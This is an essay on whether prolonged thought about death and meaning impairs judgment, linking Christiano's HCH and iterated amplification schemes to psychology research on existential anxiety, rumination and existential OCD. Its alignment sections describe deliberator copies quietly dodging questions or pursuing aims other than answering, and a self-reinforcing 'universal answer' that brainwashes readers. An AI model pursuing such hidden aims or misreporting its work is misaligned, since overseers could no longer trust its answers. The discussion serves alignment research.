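# Distress from sustained thinking about existential and philosophical questions, and what it does to judgment

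## Why does it matter whether a deliberator can bear existential questions?

Existential questions concern death, the meaning of a life, freedom, whether the world is real, and whether humanity has a future. Most people think about them now and then and get on with the day. Some cannot stop thinking about them and become anxious, detached or depressed, and a few end up in treatment. Clinicians and psychologists study these people mainly to help them.

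A less obvious reason comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Several proposals take a human's considered judgment as the standard that a powerful AI should follow, and in one of them, thousands of imagined copies of that person work on hard questions. If prolonged thought about death or infinite stakes warps the person's judgment, the AI's answers will be warped too. If such thought is painful but leaves judgment intact, the answers are fine and the pain is a separate problem. A study that finds misery among people who dwell on these questions therefore does not by itself show that their judgment is impaired.

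### Humans consulting humans

The proposal with the copies comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who posts on LessWrong as paulfchristiano. He had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and was working at the Alignment Research Center when Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) gives the definition, which dates from January 2016. A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans consulting HCH".

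The commenter Richard_Kennaway reasonably asked how this ever produces an answer, since if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, his copy must do the same. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh should answer whatever he can and split up whatever he can't. For example, Hugh might see that he could prove a mathematical conjecture if he had three smaller results, and give each of these to a separate copy. One copy may in turn need three smaller results. A copy further down proves the result he was given, and the copies pass their proofs back up to Hugh.

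Nobody can build an endless tree of Hughs, but a training method called iterated amplification aims to approximate one. Engineers record how a person answers questions alone and train a model to imitate those answers. They then give the person several copies of the model as assistants, record the new and hopefully better answers, and train a second model on those. The next round uses the second model as the assistant, and each round adds roughly one level to the tree. In practice "the human" would probably be a team with software and outside advisers. The word "deliberator" covers the person, the imagined copy, and the model that imitates one.

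No one knows whether any of it would work. Rafael Harth, commenting on paulfchristiano's definition, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes that differ in who the human is and how long each copy gets to think. Whether HCH would give superhuman answers with any human and, say, an hour per question depends on some version of the factored cognition hypothesis, the idea that people can break very hard problems into pieces that one person can solve in a short time.

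### 11,111 copies and the far future

Even a small tree contains a lot of people. If each copy asks ten sub-questions and the tree goes four levels below the top copy, there are 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 copies. Nine-tenths of them are on the bottom level, where they answer without further help.

Suppose the copy at the top gets the question "What should humanity do with the far future?" A sensible Hugh might ask how many people could live in the next million years, how much energy space travel takes, and who ought to have a say. He would also have to ask whether it is good to bring new people into existence, whether a death matters less if somebody new takes the dead person's place, how to compare outcomes of infinite value, and whether anything would give such long lives a meaning. Say four of his ten questions are existential like these. What happens further down depends on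 how many of their sub-questions are also existential. "Is death bad for the one who dies?" may break into a question about what a person loses, which is still about death, and a question about how the philosopher Epicurus argued, which is ordinary research.

| Level | Copies | Copies with an existential question, if half the sub-questions of such a question stay existential | The same, if all of them do |
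|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100 | 400 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Total | 11,111 | 625 | 4,445 |

In this example, between 6% and 40% of the copies work only on death, meaning or infinity. If that work causes one in a hundred of them to go wrong, there are six bad answers at the low end and about 44 at the high end. The fractions are invented, but the number of bad answers would still grow with the number of copies doing this work.

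A handful of bad answers among thousands would be harmless if the errors were independent, because each answer from the bottom level is one of ten that the copy above reads, and three more copies stand between that reader and the final answer. But every copy is Hugh, so if he cannot think straight about his own death, neither can the copy who checks his work. Different people might average out such a weakness, which is a decent argument for using a team.

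The total amount of thinking grows quickly as trees get larger. The commenter cousin_it asked paulfchristiano to imagine a tree with ten levels, ten queries per copy and one day of thought for each copy, which comes to about 1.1 billion copies and three million years of thinking. In response, paulfchristiano guessed that such a tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, but admitted that most people were less optimistic. Then cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to get fluent in calculus. A day isn't obviously enough to come to terms with mortality either, though no copy would have to brood for longer than that.

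### Why so much hangs on the person

In the best case Christiano defines, the system is as capable as the prediction or learning method underneath it and in line with the human's enlightened judgment, provided the human is "suitably prudent and wise". He also described a trade-off in which a guarded human makes the system weaker but gives it a better chance of staying true to what the human wants. A human who backs away from every disturbing question is therefore safe, but of little use on questions about the far future.

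The same dependence appears in a more formal construction, Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*. The author receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it, with the help of a function J that instantly answers any question. Write R(J) for the author's eventual answer. Since the author can call J at any point, R(J) should be at least as good as J. If J = R(J), more reflection changes nothing, and J counts as the author's considered judgment. The author starts the same days over for each question, with no memory of earlier ones, but is otherwise free to write programs, consult a friend or run an experiment.

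J = R(J) means only that reflection leaves the answer unchanged, so a bad answer can satisfy it too. HCH has the same problem. As cousin_it pointed out to paulfchristiano, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer back would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that the definition allows more than one solution when the chain of questions never ends, and that a designer would have to work to rule out the bad ones.

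The tree with 11,111 copies has a last level, so it has no such loophole. A milder version is still possible, in which a copy reads ten despairing answers, despairs a little, and writes an eleventh. This requires a pattern that people already fall into and a reader who tends to restore the pattern when an answer departs from it slightly, but not a magic sentence or an enemy who designs one. Despair and religious or political zeal are plausible candidates. This is speculation about a machine that doesn't exist, but it explains why a small emotional pull in one person could matter more in a tree than in that person's own life.

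People have two roles in iterated amplification, and existential distress matters differently in each. As deliberators, they supply the examples of careful reasoning from which the model learns, because nobody understands good reasoning well enough to write it down as a program. As users, they want help from the finished system, and no expert can stand in for them because the system is meant to serve what they want. Users who are prone to dread still deserve help, but dread in a deliberator is an engineering problem, which engineers can address by training the deliberator, choosing someone steadier, dividing the work differently or checking the results. These measures won't remove most human weaknesses, so the realistic hope is to use people in ways that tolerate the ones that remain.

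Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, compares human values to machine-learning systems. These systems tend to fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool them, and under distributional shift, when the inputs stop resembling the training data. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems, and warns that even "aligned" AIs could trigger them. If Dai is right, a person's sense of good and bad works within the range of situations that people have lived through, but may be close to random outside it.

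Dai's analogy fits some questions in the tree much better than others. People have always thought about death, and every culture has customs for it, but nobody has practice weighing 10^30 lives against a small chance of infinitely many. One reasonable objection is that people, unlike an image classifier, can notice that they are out of their depth and switch from gut feeling to explicit reasoning. Sometimes they can, but explicit reasoning can be misled by persuasive bad arguments, and it can go wrong in the same direction as feeling. Feeling can also correct reasoning. If a grand theory of history recommends mass killing, one hopes that horror will lead people to reject it, so it would be a mistake to treat every strong emotion in a deliberator as a fault. The analogy can't by itself show how often human judgment fails or whether distress contributes to the failures.

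### Could the deliberator be an idealized person?

One way to avoid this problem is to imagine better conditions, in which the human is in a safe and familiar place with good company, is kept away from manipulators, and takes on strange experiences only when they feel ready. Real people rarely get to choose when they have such experiences.

The idealized setting can itself make a person's deliberation unreliable. A human in such a setting may conclude that it is probably a simulation and start to behave differently, or may look after their own interests at the expense of the person outside. A model of a human may also be somewhat inaccurate, and reason sanely for an hour from a given starting state but not for a week. HCH makes it even harder to ensure that the deliberator is ready for a question, because a copy on the fourth level is given the question at the start of its day and can't choose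 when to think about whether, for example, infinite value outweighs any finite amount of suffering.

An earlier proposal gave the deliberator far more time. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify a goal for an AI by giving it a procedure for working out what is good, rather than a list of what is good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach "indirect normativity". The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) describes a procedure that takes a mathematical model of one human brain, specifies an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good, and has the AI pursue whatever the brain settles on. Christiano did not think his proposal solved the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal, as far as he knew, that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

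Centuries of reflection on the good by one mind is about as demanding a case of sustained existential thinking as anyone could design. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* starts its objection to this idea with the example of hunger. Hunger makes the blogger less charitable and worse at analysis, so perhaps the model should leave it out. But the capacity to go hungry seems to be part of what makes people care about the hungry, so perhaps the model should include hunger and make no decisions while hungry. The post treats every such choice as a hidden ethical decision that could change the outcome after hundreds of subjective years.

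Dread poses the same problem as hunger. A deliberator who cannot feel dread at the end of humanity may not grasp why anyone wants to prevent it, and one who feels it all day may not be able to think. The hunger example is one person's self-report, so it is weak evidence, but it makes clear that a calm deliberator isn't automatically a good one.

### How an answer can go wrong

The scheme needs deliberators to be reliable, which means giving accurate, calibrated and complete answers to the question asked, whatever their emotional state. A person is calibrated when their confidence matches their record, so that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true. Distress could damage reliability in four ways.

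The most familiar problem is that distress can bias judgment. A frightened copy asked for the chance that humanity dies out this century might say 40%, when the same person would have said 10% if calm. The copy might also give too low a number if it is looking for reassurance. In either case, the copy above it sees only the number and can't tell what state it was in when it answered.

Distress can also change when a person stops thinking about a question. Someone who wants to be rid of it may write "there is no answer" after ten minutes, with most of the day left, while someone else may keep rechecking the same argument until time runs out. In a tree, a copy who can't let go of a question can always pass it down instead of stopping. Commenting on paulfchristiano's definition, Vaniver warned that a Hugh who passes a question on unmodified builds an infinite tower that never does any work.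 Richard_Kennaway's remedy was that Hugh should only ask the machine questions smaller than his own.

A copy may also refuse to consider a question. An open refusal does limited damage, since the copy above it learns that a piece is missing and can try another route. Quiet avoidance is worse because the gap goes unnoticed. For example, a copy asked whether a life can have meaning if humanity ends might write a competent summary of what surveys find about life satisfaction. Designers could tell all copies to decline dangerous topics, but those topics make up a good part of a question about the far future.

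Finally, a deliberator may start to pursue an aim other than answering the question. This failure is the hardest to spot because the reasoning can still be excellent. A distressed copy might write to comfort the reader, to frighten the reader into action, or to end the exercise as soon as possible. This can also happen without distress, since a calm person who believed that one particular sentence would save the world would write that sentence whatever the question was.

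The other three failures can also happen without distress. Tired people stop early, and ignorant people give bad estimates. To blame existential distress for an error, one has to compare distressed deliberators with similar people who are not distressed, on questions whose answers can be checked. Nobody can check an answer to "What should humanity do with the far future?" If the training records include what Hugh wrote while distressed, a model that imitates him will write what a distressed Hugh would have written, whether or not the model feels anything. Whether the copies suffer is a serious question, but we don't have to answer it to judge how reliable they are.

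### Distress, disorder and going round in circles

Existential distress means anxiety, dread, guilt or low mood about meaning, death, reality, freedom or catastrophe. It need not amount to a disorder, a word clinicians generally reserve for a lasting pattern of symptoms that causes serious suffering or interferes with work, relationships or ordinary life. A student who lies awake for a week after reading about the heat death of the universe is distressed but will very likely be all right.

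A psychiatric diagnosis, or the lack of one, doesn't establish how well someone reasons. A person with a diagnosis may give careful answers about infinite value, and a person without one may panic for an afternoon and write nonsense. For a copy who exists for a single day, state of mind during that day matters more than psychiatric history. Screening out people with a history of mental illness would therefore be a crude way to choose a deliberator, and might well exclude some good ones.

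Rumination is repetitive, passive thinking about one's distress or an unresolved question, without progress towards an answer. Productive reflection can look the same from outside and hurt just as much. Suppose two people each spend six hours on whether death makes life pointless. One finishes where she began. The other realizes that she was asking two questions, whether her projects matter after she dies and whether they matter now, and that only the first frightens her. She now has a smaller question, which in HCH she could hand to a copy of herself.

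## Does dwelling on meaning and death cause distress, or does distress cause the dwelling?

Three writers blamed their own thinking for a period of misery. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, spends much of Book 1 arguing that reason can't justify ordinary beliefs about causes, the outside world or the self. In the conclusion he asks where he is, what he came from and whose anger he should dread, and imagines himself in "the deepest darkness". More reasoning doesn't help. He has dinner, plays backgammon and talks with friends, and a few hours later the arguments look so cold and ridiculous that he can't face going back to them until he is rested and curious again.

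In his *Autobiography*, John Stuart Mill recalls asking himself, at twenty, whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted came about at once, and realizing that he wouldn't. He blamed his education for training him to analyze everything and wearing away his feelings. He first felt relief when he cried over a scene in a French writer's memoirs in which a boy loses his father. Later, Wordsworth's poems helped, and so did Mill's new belief that people find happiness while aiming at something else.

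In *A Confession*, Tolstoy writes that his life "came to a standstill" and that he could think of no wish that it would be reasonable to fulfill. He was about fifty, rich and healthy, and he kept asking what any of it was for if death would end it. He found no answer in science or philosophy. His will to live returned so gradually that he hardly noticed, and he connects this with his renewed belief in God.

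Mill and Tolstoy wrote these accounts after they had recovered, and people are not very good at remembering what caused a mood. Mill's account suggests that the distress came first, since he says he already felt dull and joyless when the question occurred to him.

The direction of causation matters for HCH because each copy of Hugh has to work on whatever question it receives. If distress leads people to think about death, but such thoughts have little effect on a calm person, designers only need to start with a calm Hugh. If the thinking causes the distress, a calm Hugh will become distressed when he works on such questions. Something else, such as an anxious temperament or a death in the family, may also cause both the distress and the preoccupation with death.

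### Tillich's anxieties as a questionnaire

Psychologists who wanted to measure existential anxiety drew on the theologian Paul Tillich, whose 1952 book *The Courage to Be* divides it into three kinds, each with an everyday form and an ultimate one. The first is anxiety about fate, or what may happen to us, and its ultimate form is anxiety about death. The second is emptiness, the feeling that a particular belief has lost its meaning, and its ultimate form is meaninglessness, the feeling that nothing means anything. The third is guilt about falling short of our own standards, and its ultimate form is condemnation, the belief that our whole life fails a universal standard.

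Weems, Costa and colleagues (2004), in *Paul Tillich's theory of existential anxiety*, turned this scheme into a questionnaire with thirteen true-or-false statements, two for each of the six worries and an extra one for fate. In two groups of 225 and 331 adults, existential anxiety was common, and people who had more of it also had more symptoms of anxiety and depression.

Berman, Weems and Stickle (2006), in *Existential Anxiety in Adolescents*, gave the same questionnaire to 139 American high-school students. Seventy percent reported anxiety about emptiness, 48% about death and 30% about meaninglessness, and 96% had at least one of the six worries. Scores correlated at .53 with general anxiety and .54 with depression. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores shared a little under 30% of their variation with each measure.

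That is a fairly strong relationship, but some of it comes from the wording. One of the statements is "I often think about death and this causes me anxiety". A hospice chaplain who thinks about death every day without anxiety would have to mark it false. The questionnaire therefore can't separate dwelling from distress, and people who report anxiety about death are likely to report anxiety in general. By contrast, a student who marks "I never think about emptiness" as false gets a point for anxiety even if he thinks about it calmly, which may partly explain why emptiness ranked highest.

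van Bruggen, ten Klooster and colleagues (2017), in *The Existential Concerns Questionnaire (ECQ)*, asked 389 adults from the general population and 99 patients with anxiety or depressive disorders about death, meaninglessness, guilt, isolation and identity. The total score correlated with current distress at .62 in the general group and .53 among the patients. But three items concern only the fact that life ends, such as being frightened of one day being dead, and these correlated with distress at just .27 in the general group and .18 among the patients. The .18 could easily be due to chance.

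So people can be afraid of dying without being generally distressed. Van Bruggen and colleagues suggest that such direct reminders of death may trigger psychological defenses that weaken the correlation. A simpler explanation is that nearly everyone is somewhat afraid of death, and worries about not belonging or having wasted one's life are closer to what depressed people feel. Either way, a copy of Hugh with a question about mortality may be in less danger than the total scores suggest.

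### Having a meaning and looking for one

Older questionnaires about meaning had an even worse overlap problem. The Purpose in Life Test, for example, includes a question about whether people have seriously considered suicide, so it is partly a measure of depression. Steger, Frazier and colleagues (2006), in *The Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, wrote ten statements that avoid mood. Five are about whether people feel that their life has a meaning ("presence") and five are about whether they are looking for one ("search"). The two turn out to be nearly independent, with a correlation of −.09 in the first sample of students, so people who feel that their life has meaning search for it almost as much as people who don't.

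Among the 120 students who answered both questionnaires, depression correlated at −.48 with presence of meaning and .36 with search for meaning. Steger and colleagues did not use an anxiety scale in this sample, but they asked 151 students how often they had felt fear in the past month. Fear correlated at −.20 with presence and .25 with search. The result for presence has held up well. *The relationship between purpose in life and depression and anxiety* (Boreham and Schutte, 2023) pooled 99 samples with 66,468 people and found a correlation of −.49 between purpose and depression. People with more purpose also had lower anxiety.

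Searching for meaning is the better stand-in for dwelling on the question, but the evidence on searching is much less consistent. *New research links meaning in life to lower depression rates* (Petrova, 2026) describes a Jiangxi Normal University meta-analysis of 278 studies with more than a quarter of a million people. It found no overall relationship between searching and depression. People who searched more were more depressed in individualistic countries such as the United States, but less depressed in collectivistic countries such as China. *Validation of the Life Metaphor Questionnaire Among Chinese College Students* (2026) fits this pattern, reporting a correlation of −.14 between searching and depressive symptoms.

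If thinking about the meaning of life were depressing in itself, the correlation shouldn't change sign between countries. The researchers attribute the difference to Americans having to search alone, while Chinese people have help from family and community. It's also possible that Americans read the statements as describing a lack of something, while Chinese students read them as describing an ambition. Under either explanation, the effect depends on what the search is like, and a copy working alone on meaning for a day seems closer to the American case.

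| What people reported | Source | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a meaning | Steger and colleagues | American students | −.48 with depression |
| Searching for a meaning | Steger and colleagues | American students | .36 with depression |
| Having a meaning | *Validation of the Life Metaphor Questionnaire Among Chinese College Students* | Chinese students | −.42 with depressive symptoms |
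| Searching for a meaning | *Validation of the Life Metaphor Questionnaire Among Chinese College Students* | Chinese students | −.14 with depressive symptoms |
| Tillich's anxieties | Berman and colleagues | American teenagers | .54 with depression |
| Existential concerns, all items | van Bruggen and colleagues | Adults, mostly Dutch and German | .62 with distress |
| Fear that life ends, three items | van Bruggen and colleagues | Adults, mostly Dutch and German | .27 with distress |

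Distress may also depend on whether the search leads to a commitment. Berman and colleagues grouped teenagers by whether they had explored different goals and beliefs and whether they had committed to any. Those who were exploring but hadn't committed averaged 5.9 out of 13 on existential anxiety, compared with 4.1 for those who had explored and then committed, and 3.9 for those who had committed without exploring. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and the first group had just 27 teenagers, so this is weak evidence.

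None of these questionnaires tests how well people think, but a couple of findings hint that searchers don't think worse. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Meaning in Life Questionnaire* page, people who search more tend to ruminate more but are less dogmatic. In one of Steger and colleagues' samples, searchers had slightly better grades (.21), though an earlier sample showed no such relationship. Grades are a crude measure of judgment, but nothing here suggests that unhappy searchers are bad reasoners.

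### Brooding and pondering

In *Rumination Reconsidered*, Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema (2003) looked for different kinds of rumination in a standard questionnaire about what people do when they feel down. After they removed the items that described symptoms of depression, the rest fell into two groups, brooding and reflective pondering. Brooding means passively comparing one's situation with how things ought to be, such as by asking "Why can't I handle things better?" Reflective pondering means deliberately turning inward to understand a problem, such as by writing down one's thoughts and analyzing them.

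At any one time, people who brooded or pondered more were more depressed. But brooding predicted more depression a year later, while pondering predicted less. A single survey would have made pondering look harmful, when it may be a response to an existing low mood. Later studies have not always found that pondering helps. The questionnaire is also about people's own sadness, not death or the universe, so applying the findings to existential questions is a guess, though a reasonable one.

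During later bouts of low spirits, Mill became tormented by the idea that, if everything has a cause, he was a helpless product of his circumstances. He went over this painfully for some time before seeing that he had confused two claims: that his character had causes, and that he couldn't change it. The first didn't imply the second, because his own wish to change could be one of the causes. The idea stopped depressing him, and he used the distinction in his work on logic. In this episode the distress came before the thinking, and the thinking brought both relief and a better answer.

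### What happens over time?

*The relationship between anxiety and depression under the pandemic* gives two obvious explanations for the link between anxiety and a lack of meaning. Anxiety may leave people too exhausted and confused to appreciate what their life means, or the lack of meaning may make them anxious. A survey taken on one day can't show which came first, because either explanation would produce the same numbers.

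Longitudinal studies, which measure the same people repeatedly, give better evidence about which came first. Suppose two groups are equally anxious at age 20, but one is searching harder for meaning, and at 25 that group is more anxious. The anxiety at 25 can't have caused the searching at 20. But an anxious temperament could have caused both, and so could a slowly developing depression whose first symptom is that life seems pointless. Researchers can adjust for these causes only if they have measured them.

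*Meaning in life in emerging adults from a UK birth cohort* (2026) found that young adults who felt their life had meaning had lower odds of later depression, anxiety, self-harm and low wellbeing. Those who were searching for meaning had higher odds of later anxiety and low wellbeing, but the study did not report higher odds of later depression for them. This is the best evidence here that searching comes before some distress, at least in one individualistic country. However, the study was observational, and nobody was assigned to search for meaning.

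Having a sense of meaning also seems to help people with cancer, who have a concrete reason to think about death. The review *Meaning in life, meaning-making and posttraumatic growth in cancer patients* covers a study in which patients with a stronger sense of meaning had less depression a year later (standardized coefficient −0.47). That is a large effect, but patients who are still searching for meaning may have a different experience.

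Some research also supports the reverse direction. Dolan (2026), in *Loneliness and self-doubt mediate the link between depression and meaning in life*, describes research suggesting that depression makes people lonelier and lowers their opinion of themselves, which makes their lives feel less meaningful. *Anxiety and Depression in a Non-Clinical Sample of Young Polish Adults* fits a model in which anxiety reduces the sense of meaning, and this loss then contributes to depression. Searching for meaning played no such role. Researchers use models like these to check whether correlations are consistent with a path they chose in advance. Without repeated measurements or an experiment, the same correlations will often fit the reverse path too.

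Temperament probably explains a good part of the relationship. In the general group that van Bruggen and colleagues tested, existential concerns correlated more strongly with neuroticism, the general tendency to feel negative emotions, than with current distress (.67 against .62). Their reported correlations imply that the link between existential concerns and distress drops from .62 to roughly .3 among people with the same level of neuroticism. This adjustment may be too large, because people made miserable by existential worry will also score higher on neuroticism. Bad events such as a serious illness or a bereavement hardly mattered, with a correlation of .10 over a lifetime and less for the past year, though few people in the sample had been through many of them.

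Philosophy students would be an ideal group to follow, because their courses set when they study death, free will and skepticism, whatever their mood. A study could measure their mood before and after such a course and compare the change with that in history students. This would be cheap and much closer to the deliberator's situation than a survey, but there seems to be no good study of this kind. Until there is one, stories about gloomy philosophers are mostly evidence of who takes up philosophy and who writes about it.

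### Reminding people of death

Experiments can settle which comes first, because they randomly assign some people to think about death. Hundreds of these experiments come from research on terror management theory, which holds that people manage their fear of death by holding on to their culture's worldview and their self-esteem. Usually, one group writes for a few minutes about their own death, while the other writes about something else, such as watching television or dental pain. After a delay, both groups judge something related to their worldview. In a classic 1994 experiment, American students who had written about death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one.

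If this effect is real, it should worry anyone who wants reliable deliberators, even though these experiments often find little change in how people say they feel. A copy of Hugh who had just thought about death could report that he was calm and still favor his own side when deciding who gets a say in the far future, so monitoring his mood wouldn't catch the problem.

But the effect may not be real. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 1994 experiment at 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. Some laboratories used a procedure the original researchers had helped design, and others worked out their own from the published article. Neither version produced the effect, so the project couldn't test, as intended, whether advice from the original researchers makes a replication more successful.

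Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski (2020), who defend the theory, argued that the project's own plan required at least 40 people per condition, and that the effect reappears if one keeps only the laboratories that met this requirement and followed the expert advice. Their complaint about the plan is fair, but excluding the other laboratories leaves much less data. Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) then reanalyzed the results under many rules for which laboratories and participants to include, and found that the data mostly counted against the effect. The failure of a large, careful test to reproduce a classic result seriously weakens the case for the theory, though one failed replication doesn't refute hundreds of experiments on other outcomes.

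Both sides' results provide little evidence about sustained thinking. Writing for a few minutes and then doing a puzzle is very different from spending a day thinking about whether death matters. A long experiment might find harm that these short ones missed, or it might find that people get used to the subject.

### Confronting death on purpose

Therapy trials are longer and more relevant experiments. Treatments for death anxiety often make patients think about death more, and in more detail. In cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a patient may read obituaries, visit a cemetery, write a will or imagine dying, and may also examine beliefs such as "I couldn't cope with knowing that I was dying". If thinking about death simply caused distress, these patients should get worse.

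*The effects of psychosocial interventions on death anxiety* (Menzies, Zuccala and colleagues, 2018) combined 15 randomized trials and found that treatment reduced death anxiety by an average of 0.45 standard deviations compared with control groups. The effect was 1.7 for CBT but only 0.20 for the other therapies. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person treated with CBT ends up less afraid than about 95% of the control group, compared with about 58% for the average person given another therapy.

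An effect of 1.7 is suspiciously large for any psychological treatment. If the overall result is roughly a weighted average of the other two, CBT supplied only about a sixth of the weight, or two or three of the 15 trials. Small trials often give exaggerated results. CBT also includes more than exposure to the thought of death, so it isn't clear which part reduces the fear. The cautious conclusion is that structured confrontation with death can reduce fear of it, by an amount that is still uncertain.

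The results from van Bruggen and colleagues fit this idea loosely. Four of their items describe avoidance, such as pushing away the thought that life will end. In the general group, avoidance correlated with distress at .44, while fear of one's own death correlated with it at .27. Perhaps avoiding the thought does more harm than the thought itself, although very distressed people also have more reason to avoid it.

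Therapy differs from deliberation in ways that limit the comparison. The patients were already afraid, so they could improve, but if Hugh starts out calm, he may only be able to get worse. A therapist chose each next step and stopped the patients from repeating the same thoughts. They also came back week after week, so they could learn that the dread passes. A copy of Hugh who starts fresh with each question has no later session in which to learn this, and his goal is to answer the question, whether or not he feels better afterwards.

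## When does philosophical questioning become an obsession?

The patients in those trials were afraid of death. Other people can't stop thinking about a question about death, reality or free will, although they badly want to. Clinicians call this an existential obsession and treat it as a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). OCD affects 2–3% of people in the United States, according to *Negative self-schemas drive pathological doubt in OCD* (Schoeller, 2023).

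In the clinical sense, an obsession is a distressing, unwanted thought that keeps coming back, and a compulsion is something a person does repeatedly to relieve the distress. Many cases center on doubt, unlike the stereotype of someone who fears germs and washes their hands raw. A psychiatric *Case Report* on obsessive doubts about gender identity traces this idea back to at least 1875, when Henri Legrand du Saulle published a work on *la folie du doute* (the madness of doubt).

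Abramowitz, Juel and colleagues define existential obsessions as persistent, intrusive doubts about unanswerable questions, and sort them into four domains (*To Be or Not to Be—That Is the Obsession*, 2026). Penzel quotes three patients whose doubts roughly fit the first three domains in an article for the International OCD Foundation's newsletter (*To Be Or Not To Be, That Is The Obsession*, 2013). The free-will example in the table is invented.

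| Domain | Subject of the doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysical | Whether the world is real | How do I know I'm not in a coma, imagining my husband and children? |
| Thanatological | Death | What is the use of doing anything if we all die? |
| Ontological | Being oneself | Is the person in the mirror really me? |
| Deterministic | Free will | Did I choose to get up today, or did the past settle it before I was born? |

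The labels overlap, since philosophers would file free will and personal identity under metaphysics too. One person can have several of these doubts. Penzel's patient Marty, the student at the mirror, also worries that people are tiny specks in a vast universe. Doubting that the world is real is a different symptom from feeling that it is unreal, and a person can have the first with or without the second.

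### Compulsions that look like thinking

To an onlooker, someone with an existential obsession usually just seems to be thinking. The obsession is a doubt, and the compulsions are attempts to resolve it. People rerun arguments, look up articles that disprove the frightening thought, ask friends about it, or tell themselves that it will be all right. Penzel counts all of this as compulsive, along with the hours people spend analyzing why they have the thought.

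Penzel's patient Steve, a 26-year-old programmer, spends all day thinking about the purpose of life. He keeps returning to the thought that he will die and nobody will remember him, and then he asks why anyone should do anything.

A colleague mentions a retirement party, and Steve thinks that in a hundred years nobody will know he lived. Most people have had this thought and let it pass. Steve feels he must resolve it now, because he thinks that if his work doesn't matter, he has no reason to finish the program he is writing. After going over the arguments for an hour, he decides that his work matters to the people who use it today, and he feels better. Then he remembers that those people will die too, and he suspects that he accepted the argument only because he wanted to feel better. He feels he has to start again, now knowing that his best answer failed.

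People keep seeking reassurance because it does bring relief. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, interviewed ten patients with OCD and ten with health anxiety. All ten with OCD said that reassurance typically made them feel better, but both groups said that the effect soon wore off. One patient described the return of the doubt as "like getting grabbed in the guts again". These patients mostly asked about things like contamination, taps and harming people, not the purpose of life, but Penzel reports the same pattern for existential doubts. An answer satisfies the person for a few minutes, and then a new doubt appears, usually a variation on the old one.

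It isn't clear why the relief is so short. *Doubting what you already know* hypothesizes that people with obsessive symptoms give too little weight to what they already know, look for new information, and then briefly give it too much weight. On this account, Steve's argument could seem decisive at three o'clock and worthless ten minutes later, although the argument hasn't changed.

His way of reasoning may make things worse. *Two Reasoning Strategies in Patients With Psychological Illnesses* reports experiments in which patients with other anxiety disorders tended to look for evidence that confirmed the danger they feared, while patients with obsessions tried to refute it. Trying to refute a frightening idea is often good intellectual practice, but a thorough person who tries to rule out every way that life could be pointless will think of new ones.

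### Why checking makes people less sure

Experiments support the last step of the cycle, in which the doubt comes back stronger, at least for ordinary checking. Research summarized by Gangemi (2015) found that checking increases obsessional doubt, which leads to more checking. Van den Hout and Kindt (2003) offer an explanation in *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*. Someone who turns off a stove for the first time sees the knob, the ring and the light. By the twentieth time, the stove is so familiar that they register only the idea "stove, off". Their memory of turning it off is therefore less vivid and detailed, so they distrust it.

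The meta-analysis *OCD-like checking in the lab* pooled 28 experiments on repeated checking, with 1,662 participants in total. Many of the experiments used a virtual gas stove. Repeated checking greatly reduced the vividness and detail of people's memories and their confidence in them. Experimenters have generally found little or no change in accuracy.

There is some evidence that people become less certain of what a sentence means when they repeat it. In her dissertation, Karin Giele found this effect in healthy people, and more repetitions made it stronger. If someone repeats "nothing lasts, so nothing matters" fifty times, the words may start to seem strange. They could easily mistake this strangeness for a sign that they have missed something deep.

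If the same thing happens with philosophical arguments, someone who rechecks a sound argument all day may become poorly calibrated, reporting 60% confidence in it when 90% would be right. This is a guess, but a simple experiment could test it by giving people a valid argument, having half of them go through it twenty times, and asking everyone how sure they are.

### Intolerance of uncertainty

Most people can live without knowing whether the universe has a purpose. Psychologists use the term "intolerance of uncertainty" for a lasting tendency to react badly to not knowing, in thought, feeling and behavior. Someone with a strong tendency of this kind wants the doubt gone, and an answer like "probably not" doesn't remove it.

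Ünver, Tatlı and colleagues (2026), in *Associations between childhood trauma, intolerance of uncertainty, and symptom severity*, gave a questionnaire on intolerance of uncertainty to 82 patients with OCD and 82 people with no psychiatric disorder. On a scale from 12 to 60, the patients averaged 39.3 and the others 32.1. The difference is substantial (0.75 standard deviations), but if scores follow a bell curve, about one in five of the healthy people would still score above the average patient. The gap was wider on items about being unable to act when unsure (0.96 standard deviations) than on items about worrying over what might happen (0.41). Patients with higher scores also tended to have more severe OCD, but the correlation was .35, so intolerance of uncertainty accounts for only about 12% of the variation in severity. Because participants were surveyed only once, the study can't show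 the direction of causation.

Intolerance of uncertainty isn't specific to OCD. *Adventurous Play as a Mechanism for Reducing Risk for Childhood Anxiety* lists studies that link it to social anxiety, panic disorder and post-traumatic stress. Questionnaires may also exaggerate its role in OCD. In one task in a Harvard dissertation by Hezel (2017), a comparison group preferred a bad outcome to an uncertain one, but people with OCD did not. But six of the ten OCD patients whom Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed said they sought reassurance because they needed certainty, and none of the health-anxiety patients gave that reason.

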